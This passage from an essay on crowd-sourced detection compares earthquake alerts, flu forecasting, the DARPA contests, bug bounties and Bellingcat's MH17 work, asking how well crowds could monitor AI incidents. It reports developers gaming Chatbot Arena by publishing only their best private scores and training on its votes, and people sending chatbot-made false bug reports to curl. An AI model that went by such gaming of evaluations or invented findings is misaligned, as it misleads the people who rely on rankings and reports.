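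On 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two more false alerts, for earthquakes supposedly 55 km off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that the official seismic network had no record of activity there. Google apologized and temporarily disabled the system in Brazil, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*. Two false events would barely change the precision figure, but these reached residents of Brazil's two largest cities. Kerns (2026) reports in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* that in October 2026 Google expanded the alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200. The early false alarm rate may not hold in the new regions.

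### When the system underestimates an earthquake

The precision figure counts an alert as correct if any earthquake occurred, even if the system badly misjudged its size. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, the system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the system underestimated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000.

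About half a million people got the "Be Aware" alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. The system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. It also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day, for which it sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

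Large earthquakes are hard to size early because they are still growing when the alert has to go out. The rupture in Türkiye took close to 80 seconds and spread along 350 km of fault. The long rupture also violently shook places far from the epicentre, so an accurate early warning would have been unusually valuable.

The Earthquake Network did better with far fewer phones. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that the network had 53 phones monitoring within 100 km of the epicentre and detected the earthquake after 12.1 seconds, using 20 of them. The app infers magnitude from how hard phones shake in the first few seconds, using a formula fitted to past earthquakes. The size of its alert zones implies an initial estimate of about magnitude 7.1. It warned 382 users of strong shaking, up to 58 seconds ahead. Google's failure was therefore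 not an inevitable result of using phones. However, seismologists disagree about whether an earthquake's final size can be determined from its first seconds, and one success is weak evidence that it can.

The user-funded app then went from 33,000 to 225,000 Turkish users within hours. The surge overloaded its servers, and it missed the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that struck nine hours after the first.

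Google changed its algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake. This time the system produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts. But the engineers already knew the right answer, so the rerun could not rule out overfitting, where a detector is tuned so closely to past data that it fails on new data. Better evidence comes from earthquakes that struck later. The median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years (Stogaitis 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*), but most of those earthquakes were presumably much smaller than the one in Türkiye.

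### The Marmara and Venezuela earthquakes

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul. Mousavi and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, found that the system detected it after 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. In Google's earlier account, Stogaitis reported that the first alert came at 8.0 seconds and that the system sent over 11 million alerts.

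The study reports 99% precision, meaning that almost everyone living in the area that got the "Be Aware" alert was somewhere that shook. This figure does not measure the share of alarms that turn out to be real. The "Take Action" alert did much worse, because the system estimated the magnitude at no more than about 6.0 and drew the zone for strong shaking too small.

| | "Be Aware" | "Take Action" |
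|---|---|---|
| People who should have been covered | about 40 million | about 8 million |
| Covered before the shaking | 90% | almost none |
| Covered too late | very few | about 1% |
| Not covered | 9% | about 99% |

These figures count everybody living in an area, whether or not they had an Android phone. Most people in the strong-shaking zone received at least the weaker alert. But the earthquake struck at lunchtime, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker alert would have woken few people at night. The system also sent no alerts for the aftershocks that followed within minutes, partly because their waves overlapped.

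The study found that phones picked up the earthquake before the official seismic stations did. The nearest phones were 23 km from the epicentre and the nearest station was 25 km from it, so the first waves probably reached the phones only about a third of a second sooner. The number of phones was likely a bigger advantage, since 560 triggered within 30 km of the epicentre, where there were only two official stations. A newer official system may be nearly as fast. In October 2025, the Kandilli Observatory's system in Istanbul issued its first alert 8.4 seconds into a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in the same region, according to Daily Sabah's *New earthquake early warning system improves safety in Türkiye* (2025).

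Venezuela had no national warning system when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. Phones sensed the first earthquake within three seconds, and warnings began going out six seconds later, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). Google's system treated the two earthquakes as one large event and sent 11.4 million alerts, including nearly 1.4 million at the "Take Action" level. It therefore did not repeat its near-total failure of 2023.

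Even so, many people in the worst-hit areas probably did not get the top alert. The Pan American Health Organization estimated in its *Situation Report No.1* (2026) that about 3.9 million people experienced severe shaking, well above the threshold for a "Take Action" alert. Not all of them had Android phones, so the two numbers do not give a hit rate. Simon writes that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, but gives no method. In Harvard's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi calls posted videos some of the strongest evidence that the system worked. The videos do show that alerts arrived before the shaking, but they leave out people who got no warning and so had nothing comparable to film.

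### Reports from people who felt the shaking

The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC), which pools data from seismological institutes, also detects earthquakes from people's online reactions. Its LastQuake system watches for sudden jumps in visits to its websites, launches of its app and tweets containing the word "earthquake". Bossu, Fallou and colleagues, who work on the system, report that it typically detects an earthquake in 20 to 100 seconds and, in the vast majority of cases, before the earthquake is located from seismic data.

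LastQuake registered the 2015 Nepal earthquake after 5 minutes and 18 seconds, about 13 minutes before the US Geological Survey's (USGS) first seismic report (Akpan, 2015, *This app spots earthquakes before seismic reports*). In Türkiye in 2023, it took less than 70 seconds (SCOR Foundation, *How was LastQuake used in the immediate aftermath*). By then the destructive waves had travelled up to about 245 km, so detection from human reactions is usually too slow to warn people of the shaking. It is more useful for telling rescuers and the public what has just happened.

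People also raise more false alarms than phones do. MIT Technology Review reports that in a retrospective test on earthquakes from 2016 and 2017, crowd detections alone were 85% accurate, and adding seismic station data raised accuracy to 97%. In April 2014, a sonic boom in California caused a surge in web traffic and posts like the one that follows an earthquake. LastQuake filtered it out because it also requires three eyewitnesses to complete a questionnaire about the shaking, and nobody had used it to confirm an earthquake.

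The USGS built its own system to detect earthquakes from tweets but did not immediately publish its detections, because anybody can post a false warning. An early version detected only 48 of 5,175 earthquakes, according to *A framework for detecting unfolding emergencies using humans as sensors*. Many of the others were probably too small or too remote for anybody to tweet about, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the system detected earthquakes that people felt.

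The agency makes much more use of "Did You Feel It?", an online questionnaire about how strong the shaking was. Within minutes the answers help refine the USGS map of shaking, and after about 20 minutes the map feeds into an estimate of the earthquake's impact, according to PreventionWeb. The reports also cover places without instruments. But language and technology barriers keep some people from responding. *The Intensity Gap* (Knodel, Wald and colleagues, 2025) notes that the results are accurate when there are many responses.

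David Wald of the USGS said in Nextgov's *Mineral, Va., quake?* (2011) that few pranksters sent the site false reports, and that people more often wrote again to correct a mistake, such as a wrong ZIP code. The site also frequently gets a dozen or so reports of earthquakes below magnitude 2.0 from people close to the epicentre, although seismologists used to believe that nobody could feel earthquakes that small.

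### Which of these conditions AI incidents meet

Crowds detect earthquakes well because the signal is physical and predictable, many sensors pick it up without effort from their owners, few people have a reason to fake it, and instruments soon show what happened. AI incidents rarely meet all four conditions.

An earthquake's waves spread at known speeds, so software can test whether a set of phone triggers fits an earthquake. AI incidents have no such common pattern, and even deciding whether something is an incident takes judgement. For example, the OECD's incident monitor includes the entry *Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela* (2026), even though the entry's summary describes AI reducing harm.

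Even an AI product with hundreds of millions of users may generate too few reports of the same incident for this kind of detection. An earthquake shakes every phone in a city, so the servers can discard triggers that other phones don't confirm. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice may produce a single complaint, which the same filter would discard. The closest match to an earthquake is a fault that affects many users at once, such as an outage or a bad update. It could be detected from a jump in visits to a status page, much as EMSC detects earthquakes from web traffic. An AI agent that leaves similar messages on many public websites is a partial match, because several people can find traces of the same event.

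Honest reporting is harder to count on. Most users who report a product fault have little reason to invent it, but some want attention or dislike the company, and faking a report is much easier than faking an earthquake. One person can fake a chatbot screenshot in a minute, whereas faking an earthquake on Google's system would take many phones shaking in the right order.

Quick confirmation is the condition that AI incidents most clearly fail to meet. Google checks its earthquake detections against earthquake catalogues and the public's reports. Within five hours of the Marmara earthquake, 239,779 people in the region had answered Google's question about whether they had felt shaking, and 97% said yes. Because confirmation is so quick, engineers can count misses as well as false alarms and correct the software after each one. No equivalent catalogue of AI incidents exists, and confirming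 a single report can require the developer's logs.

The failed alerts in Türkiye show how much a known event helps outsiders detect a failure. The OECD's entry treats the alert system as AI, so its failure to warn people was arguably an AI malfunction. BBC reporters spent months asking people across the earthquake zone whether they had received a "Take Action" alert before the shaking. They found nobody who had, and published this in 2023. Google had told them that the system "performed well", and its researchers published the details of the failure only in 2025. The BBC's report came about two years before Google's public account, though Google had the logs and could have known much earlier. The reporters knew exactly when and where people should have been warned, a starting point that outsiders lack when an AI system fails its users one at a time.

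## Failed forecasts, sabotaged contests and flooded inboxes

Most crowd signals are easier to fake or slower to check than an earthquake alert. They can fail without malice, as Google's flu estimates did, or because someone gains from corrupting or flooding them.

### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate US flu levels from Google searches. The official measure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like symptoms. The CDC's figures lagged by one to two weeks, and Google's estimates by about a day.

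To build the model described in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) started with 50 million of the most common US searches, on any topic. Software tested how well each search's weekly popularity alone matched the CDC's figures in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. It then ranked the searches and combined the top ones. The combination worked best with 45 searches, so the team used those in the final model, which they fitted to 1,152 data points from 128 weeks in each of the nine regions.

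With so many candidates, some will match by luck. If an unrelated search had a one-in-a-million chance of tracking flu that closely, about 50 of the 50 million would do so, which is more than the 45 in the final model. The 1,152 points also hold less information than the same number of independent points would, because they cover only four flu seasons and flu tends to rise and fall in all regions at roughly the same time. Anything Americans mostly search for in winter therefore has a good chance of fitting. Searches about high school basketball reached the top 100 and "oscar nominations" came 81st, though the cut-off at 45 happened to exclude both.

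Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 weeks of data they had held back, and its average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But those weeks contained another ordinary winter, so a search term that merely followed the seasons would also have passed the test.

### The missed pandemic and the overestimates

H1N1 reached the US in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the original model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with the CDC's figures between late March and early August. The model also underestimated flu for the rest of the year. Almost half of the search volume in the model was for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than expected.

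Google released a new model that September that used about 160 searches more directly related to flu. Its correlation for the same spring and summer was 0.95. But Google had used data from those months to build the model, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would have worked at the time. Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage.

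Flu Trends next failed in the opposite direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate was at one point more than double the CDC's, and it put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, as Ginsberg and colleagues had warned it could, but one winter's scare can't explain two years of errors. Google's changes to its search engine are another likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. These changes altered the behaviour that Flu Trends measured. Outsiders could not check how much this mattered, because Google never published the full list of searches.

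Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the service's reputation for hubris "probably misplaced", noting that the best-known criticism followed a season with unusually large errors. That is a fair point about the average week, but health officials most need good estimates in unusual seasons.

### A model that kept learning from official counts

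*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model that combines Google searches with the CDC's past reports. The model refits every week to the previous two years of data and drops search terms that add nothing, keeping an average of 14 out of 100. The table divides its typical error by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate.

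| | March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Past CDC figures only | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Over the whole period, repeating last week's number would have produced less than half the error of Flu Trends. The pandemic figure probably makes Flu Trends look more accurate than it was, because it comes from a later version that Google may have tuned on pandemic data. Yang and colleagues also ran their test after the fact, though they gave ARGO only the CDC reports up to the week before each estimate.

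ARGO still underestimated flu at the very start of the 2009 pandemic because data from past seasons lowered its estimate. The error was corrected the following week, when the model gave more weight to searches. Official data therefore made the crowd's signal more accurate on average but weakened it at the start of something new, when a lead over officials is most valuable.

### Ten balloons and a reward for recruiting

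Nobody is known to have tried to mislead Flu Trends, but two contests run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, show what happens when people do try. On 5 December 2009 DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the US and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found them in 8 hours, 52 minutes and 41 seconds, according to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*.

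The team had heard about the contest only a few days earlier and had to recruit quickly. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain its reward scheme, which set aside $4,000 for each balloon. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250, and the remaining $250 goes to charity. A chain of *r* people costs

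$4,000 × (1 − 1/2ʳ),

so the team could never overspend, however long the chain became. If the whole $4,000 had gone to the finder, every new recruit would have been a competitor. Under this scheme, people could earn money by recruiting, and a finder's $2,000 did not shrink when the chain was long. The team signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

The scheme rewarded people for inventing recruits. Dave could have made up three people, pretended that each had recruited the next, and reported the balloon under the last name. He would have collected $3,750 instead of $2,000, while Carol's share would have fallen from $1,000 to $125. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this, possibly because the contest ended before anybody thought of it.

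False sightings were a much bigger problem. The team received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 (at most 20%) were accurate. It had no time to write software to sort them, so members checked them by hand. Several people usually reported each real balloon, and they described its location in slightly different ways, such as by address, crossroads or landmark. Fake sightings also arrived in groups, but the reports in a group tended to give identical locations. IP addresses exposed other fakes, including a report of a balloon in Florida that came from the Los Angeles area.

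The team also checked photographs for a banner on the balloon and an attendant beside it, two details that DARPA had not announced. These checks caught most of the altered pictures, although *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) mentions that some fabricated ones showed people posing as DARPA officials.

The teams also had two advantages that volunteers looking for AI incidents usually lack. They knew there were exactly ten balloons, and they could see on DARPA's website which of their guesses were right.

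### How two people wrecked a crowd's puzzle

In 2011 DARPA offered $50,000 for reassembling five shredded documents from pictures of the pieces. The hardest had more than 6,000 pieces. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* describes a team at the University of California San Diego that put the puzzles on a website where anybody could move the pieces. Like the MIT team, it offered money for recruiting. If it won, it would pay $1 for each correctly matched edge and 50 cents to the recruiter of the person who matched it. More than 3,600 people joined. They solved the first three puzzles in four days and fixed nearly 90% of one another's honest mistakes within minutes.

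The crowd could not cope with deliberate damage. On the fourth puzzle, 342 users had made 39,299 moves over 38 hours when one attacker undid all their progress with 416 moves in 55 minutes. The San Diego team restored a saved copy, blocked accounts and internet addresses, made registration compulsory and limited users to one move every 30 seconds, but the attacker kept returning with new email addresses and through a neighbour's wifi. Hundreds of volunteers left and did not come back after the puzzle was restored. No new productive user joined, and those who stayed were nearly ten times slower to recover from setbacks. The prize went to a team that used image-matching software and had people check its suggestions.

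Working out who was responsible took far longer than the attacks. An anonymous email claimed its sender had recruited many hackers from the message board 4chan, and the San Diego team believed it was fighting a large group. Three years later, after six months of work on the logs, the data scientist Nicolas Stefanovitch concluded that two people had done almost all the damage. Many of the accounts that looked most suspicious belonged to genuine users who were moving pieces quickly to repair the damage, so an automatic ban on suspicious accounts could have removed the puzzle's best defenders.

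The main attacker was a programmer on a rival team. He argued that his sabotage was within the rules and realistic, since an enemy might also try to stop people from reconstructing its documents. But he also admitted to doing it for fun, so a monitoring project can't assume it is safe just because nobody would profit from attacking it.

An attacker could do more harm in the shredder contest than in the balloon hunt. A false balloon sighting wasted time but could not erase a true one, whereas the shredder volunteers all worked on the same board, where an attacker could undo other people's work. A list of AI incidents where people can add reports but not alter anyone else's is more like the balloon hunt, though it could still lose volunteers who get tired of sorting through fakes.

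Manuel Cebrian, who was on both the MIT and San Diego teams, later worked with Victor Naroditskiy to study such contests using game theory. Cebrian told the article's author that the expected outcome was for everyone to attack, however difficult an attack was. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* adds that the incentive is strongest where an attack does the most damage. These results are about rivals competing for a prize, which most volunteer monitoring doesn't have. The closest parallel is probably commercial, because a developer could gain from discrediting a damaging report and its competitors could gain from inventing one.

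Attacks on open contests were fairly common. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) lists the unexpected lesson from each of ten such challenges between 2009 and 2018, and four of those lessons concerned misinformation, sabotage or both.

### When companies choose which votes to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that the press and the industry follow closely. The Arena is a useful test of whether a crowd's judgement stays reliable when the results matter a great deal to companies, although its voters are not looking for incidents.

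*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best score inflates it even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing is real, but the public can't tell how much without seeing the other 26 scores.

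Developers that appeared more often also collected more data on what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is overfitting again, but here the companies adapt their products to the crowd that judges them. A developer could do the same with any public monitor whose tests it can predict.

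Several of the study's researchers had a stake in its findings because they worked at Cohere, which competes with the favoured developers. They began investigating in November 2024 after noticing that the Arena seldom showed Cohere's model. In December the Arena's operators published a policy promising consistent sampling, but the researchers still saw disparities.

The operators disputed the study, saying that developers were free to submit more models and that one company's heavier testing was not unfair to the others. But equal access would not remove the bias as long as developers can withhold their lower scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

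### Bug reports that cost almost nothing to write

Reports can also overwhelm a monitor when their senders mean no harm. The free program curl, which transfers files over the internet, used to pay outsiders who found security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that this "bug bounty" had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. The project's page on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, shows only $16,300, perhaps because other funders paid the rest.

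With a reward of $1,150 for a real flaw, a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth about $11.50 to the person who sends it. That hardly justifies a day of studying code, but it easily justifies a few minutes with a chatbot. If each such report took an hour to check, reviewers would spend about 100 hours for every real flaw.

Stenberg tried several ways to keep such reports out, according to the technology news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before submitters stopped admitting it. Banning submitters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards give people "too strong incentives to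 find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but soon decided this was a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that reporting would return to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards.

Rejecting every report written with AI would also have been a mistake. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Ending the payments was better targeted, because it removed a reason to send guesses while still letting people report real flaws. It may also have put off some skilled researchers who relied on the money. People who report AI incidents are seldom paid, so money gives them less reason to send guesses, although attention can reward someone who posts a fake chatbot screenshot.

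### Defences that worked

Recalibration worked best when it was continuous. Google retuned Flu Trends after the 2009 failure, but within two years it started overestimating flu. ARGO, which refits every week, missed the peak of the 2012–13 season by one week, while Flu Trends missed it by three or four. Continuous recalibration depends on a steady supply of confirmed cases. Without an official count, an AI incident monitor could investigate a random sample of its own alarms each month and use the results to adjust its filters. That would measure what share of its alarms were real, but not how many incidents it missed.

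Reporters' track records helped in the balloon hunt. A team from five universities found five balloons by searching only public posts. It discounted isolated tweets from new accounts with no followers and gave more weight to established users who attached photographs with location data. Curl's bans failed because banned users could open new accounts, but they would gain much less by doing so if new accounts started with little trust. The San Diego puzzle team planned to restrict the work to its best performers, but by then the attacks had driven people away.

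A person harmed by an AI product may report only once in their life. A monitor that ranked reports purely by track record would put these people last, even though they are often the closest witnesses. A monitor therefore needs another way to check their reports.

Independent confirmation can help separate real reports from false ones. A team from Georgia Tech telephoned people who reported balloons and, when it couldn't reach them, called businesses nearby. It located nine of the ten balloons and never received a report of the tenth. The five-university team asked people near a reported sighting to go and look, which confirmed a balloon in Portland and exposed a faked photograph from Providence. When teams sent somebody to check, they typically had an answer less than two hours after the first report.

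Comparing the wording of reports, as the MIT team did, probably works less well now that a language model can describe one invented event in dozens of ways. Sending someone to look would still work for a balloon. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent is for a second person to reproduce the fault or find separate traces of it, which is hard when the developer has already changed the system or the only evidence is in a private conversation.

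## Case reports from open-source investigation

Open-source investigators work only with publicly accessible material, such as posts, images, logs and records. Unlike the balloon teams, who could send somebody to check a sighting, they usually have to check it from a distance. Their best-documented success followed the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Independent researchers traced the missile launcher to a Russian brigade, and official investigators publicly reached the same conclusion more than three years later. But in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit searched public photographs for the Boston Marathon bombers and accused innocent people.

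### Fixing a video to a place and time

The basic steps are to save the material, establish where and when it was recorded, look for independent confirmation, and publish the reasoning so others can test it.

A missile brought down MH17 on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The same day, a video appeared online that supposedly showed a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher, in the separatist-held town of Snizhne. Eliot Higgins, who had just founded the investigative website Bellingcat, downloaded the video before it disappeared from YouTube. Bellingcat's *Geolocating the Missile Launcher Linked to the Downing of MH17* (2014) explains how he located the launcher.

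Higgins asked his Twitter followers where the road was, and several pointed to the same stretch south of the town centre. It had the right layout, a dual carriageway with trees down the middle and a slight bend. The camera was clearly above the rooftops, so it had to be on a hill or a tall building. Google Earth showed no hills nearby, but there were apartment blocks to the north. Higgins then worked out what else should be visible from there and found it on the satellite image, including a red roof and a single tree between two junctions. A road with only a similar layout would probably have failed these checks.

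Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) used shadows to estimate that a photograph of the launcher in Snizhne was taken at about 1:30 p.m. Associated Press reporters had separately seen a launcher parked there about three hours before the crash, or around 1:20 p.m.

Publishing the reasoning also made it easier to settle disputes. Russia's defence ministry claimed that a video of the launcher with a missile missing was filmed in a town under Ukrainian government control, and cited the text on a billboard as proof. Bellingcat traced the scene to separatist-held Luhansk, where a resident's photograph of the billboard showed different text from what the ministry had cited. Ukraine's security service had also misleadingly placed a picture of the suspected launcher beside one of a Ukrainian launcher, number 312, as if they were the same vehicle. Bellingcat's *Is this Ukrainian Buk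 a Clue in the MH17 Investigation* (2015) used later photographs to tell the two apart.

Open-source investigation can be very slow. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a related video that took 19 months to locate. Satellite images didn't show many of the possible military camps clearly, and Bellingcat had to ask a Ukrainian journalist to try contacting the defence ministry.

### Matching the launcher to a brigade

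On 8 September 2014, Bellingcat's *Images Show the Buk that Downed Flight MH17, Inside Russia* linked the launcher to a convoy that Russian residents had filmed near the Ukrainian border in June. Only three launchers in the convoy lacked railings on the back of the turret. Two had legible numbers, 231 and 232. The third had traces of a painted-over number and white marks in the same positions as those on the launcher in Ukraine.

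The convoy's registration plates carried the code for the Moscow Military District. Bellingcat considered two brigades with Buk launchers and ruled out one because it used a different code, which left the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk. A sergeant in that brigade had posted a photograph of a truck with the same registration plate as one in the convoy.

The fuller report in November used 16 videos of the convoy and added a comparison of the dents in the launcher's side skirt, the metal strip above its tracks. The launcher from the convoy was the closest match among those the team compared.

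Several ordinary marks can together identify a vehicle if they are independent. Suppose each of five features appears on a quarter of launchers. An unrelated launcher would match all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The brigade had 18 launchers of this type, so the chance that one of the other 17 also matched would be under 2%. However, Bellingcat chose its features after seeing the pictures, so it ran some of the same risk of overfitting as Google did when it chose flu searches. Comparing the launcher with others from Russia and Ukraine reduced that risk.

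### How large the lead was

The Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, ran the official criminal investigation. The table compares when Bellingcat and the JIT published their findings.

| Finding | Bellingcat | JIT | Bellingcat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher near Snizhne; field it fired from | 17 July 2014 (launcher only) | 28 September 2016 | 2 years, 2 months |
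| Launcher came from Russia | 8 September 2014 | 28 September 2016 | 2 years, 3 weeks |
| Launcher belonged to the 53rd Brigade | 8 September 2014 ("likely") | 24 May 2018 | 3 years, 8 months |
| Sergey Dubinskiy was involved | February 2017 | 19 June 2019 | 2 years, 4 months |

The first row overstates the lead, because Higgins had located a vehicle, while the JIT identified the field it fired from. The last row covers only Dubinskiy, a separatist commander who directed the launcher's transport. Bellingcat wrote in July 2017 that it knew who had organized the transport in Ukraine (Bellingcat, 2017). DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Bellingcat published a list of 12 people on the day prosecutors named Dubinskiy and three other suspects.

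Other officials were much faster than the JIT. On 19 July, Ukraine's security service said at a briefing covered by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center (2014) that a Russian crew had fired a Buk from near Snizhne. That was two days after Higgins located the launcher but 51 days before Bellingcat linked it to the Russian convoy. But Ukraine was fighting the separatists and had an obvious reason to blame Russia. On 22 July, Associated Press' *U.S. Officials* (2014) reported that senior US intelligence officials had no evidence of direct Russian government involvement. Bellingcat made its accusation later than Ukraine did, but it gave people outside government a way to check the claim.

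The JIT may also have known more than it published. When it named the brigade in 2018, it acknowledged that Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion earlier. According to the JIT's *Update investigation JIT MH17* (2018), it took a lot of time to gather and validate evidence that would stand up in court, and revealing how much investigators knew could damage the case. The table measures leads in publication, so it could overstate how much earlier open-source investigators reached their conclusions.

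The earliest public traces are tweets about the launcher from residents of Torez, a town on its route. The tweets began at 12:07 p.m., more than four hours before the missile hit the plane. The residents had noticed a weapon but could not have known that it would destroy an airliner. The crash gave investigators a reason to collect the posts, and a place and date to search.

### What the officials added

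On 17 November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder over the downing of flight MH17 and acquitted a fourth. The court used public photographs and videos, but most of the evidence about the defendants' roles came from intercepted phone calls. The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes how phone mast data confirmed that the people discussing the missile launcher had travelled along its route. A protected witness who had fought for the separatists described seeing the launch.

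Officials also had the wreckage and the victims' bodies. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Introduction to research sources and forensic investigation*, they compared 341 steel fragments from the aircraft and 29 from bodies with parts of Buk missiles, and ran three test detonations. One bow-tie-shaped fragment from a crew member's body weighed 5.7 grams. The defence argued that this was too light, since such pieces weigh 8.1 grams before an explosion, but in a test some of them weighed only 2.5 grams after detonation.

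Official checks also made the photographs more valuable. Two sets of pictures, from Torez and Snizhne, showed the missile's smoke trail. Each set gave only a direction, but the two directions crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, near the launch field. The photographer from Torez testified, and forensic examiners inspected the camera and its memory card. The Snizhne pictures came from the internet, and nobody identified who took them.

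The JIT later obtained army transport orders from officers' email accounts, and the number plates in the orders matched those in the convoy videos. This confirmed Bellingcat's work more strongly than the JIT's own comparison of the launcher's marks, because both groups had used many of the same images to compare the marks.

Neither group established who fired the missile or why. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) focused on officers from the brigade's 2nd battalion, whose vehicles made up most of the convoy. The JIT later concluded that the launcher came from the 3rd battalion. Its leads on the crew pointed to both battalions, but it could not confirm any of them.

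Others were less cautious and, in July and September 2022, circulated names and photographs of four soldiers on Twitter, claiming that the soldiers had shot down MH17. Investigators obtained the material behind the posts, which included a 2015 personnel list they already had. The Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) reports that investigators found no indication that any of the four was involved. The press conference took place almost seven months after the first posts.

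### The wrong suspects in Boston

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Users of a Reddit forum called "findbostonbombers" collected photographs of the crowd and, following the official investigation, looked for people with black rucksacks, as Rappler reported. Spectators with rucksacks, unlike missile launchers on public roads, are too common to stand out. If the pictures showed 20,000 people and 2% of them had a black rucksack, 400 people would match, and at most two would be the bombers.

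After the FBI released pictures of the two suspects, people on Reddit and Twitter speculated that one was Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing since 15 March. They also drew conclusions from fragments of police scanner talk, according to The World (2016). Neither Tripathi's resemblance to the suspect nor the scanner talk showed that he had been at the marathon. Users also named other innocent people, including 17-year-old Salah Barhoun (Metro US's *Reddit apologizes for Boston bombing ‘witch hunt’*) and Mike Mulugeta (IBTimes UK's *Boston Marathon Bombings*).

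Reddit's voting system helped the accusations spread. Thousands of votes put one post identifying a supposed suspect on the front page, where hundreds of thousands of visitors could see it (Rivas (2013), in *Reddit*). Users could vote without checking anything, so the votes were not independent confirmation the way several sightings of a balloon were.

Tripathi's family, who were still searching for him, faced what WGBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) calls a three-hour media siege, which ended when police released the real suspects' names. On 23 April a university rowing team found a body in Providence, and two days later the authorities identified it as Tripathi's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing* reports that police said the body had been in the water for "some time", so he had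 probably died before anyone accused him.

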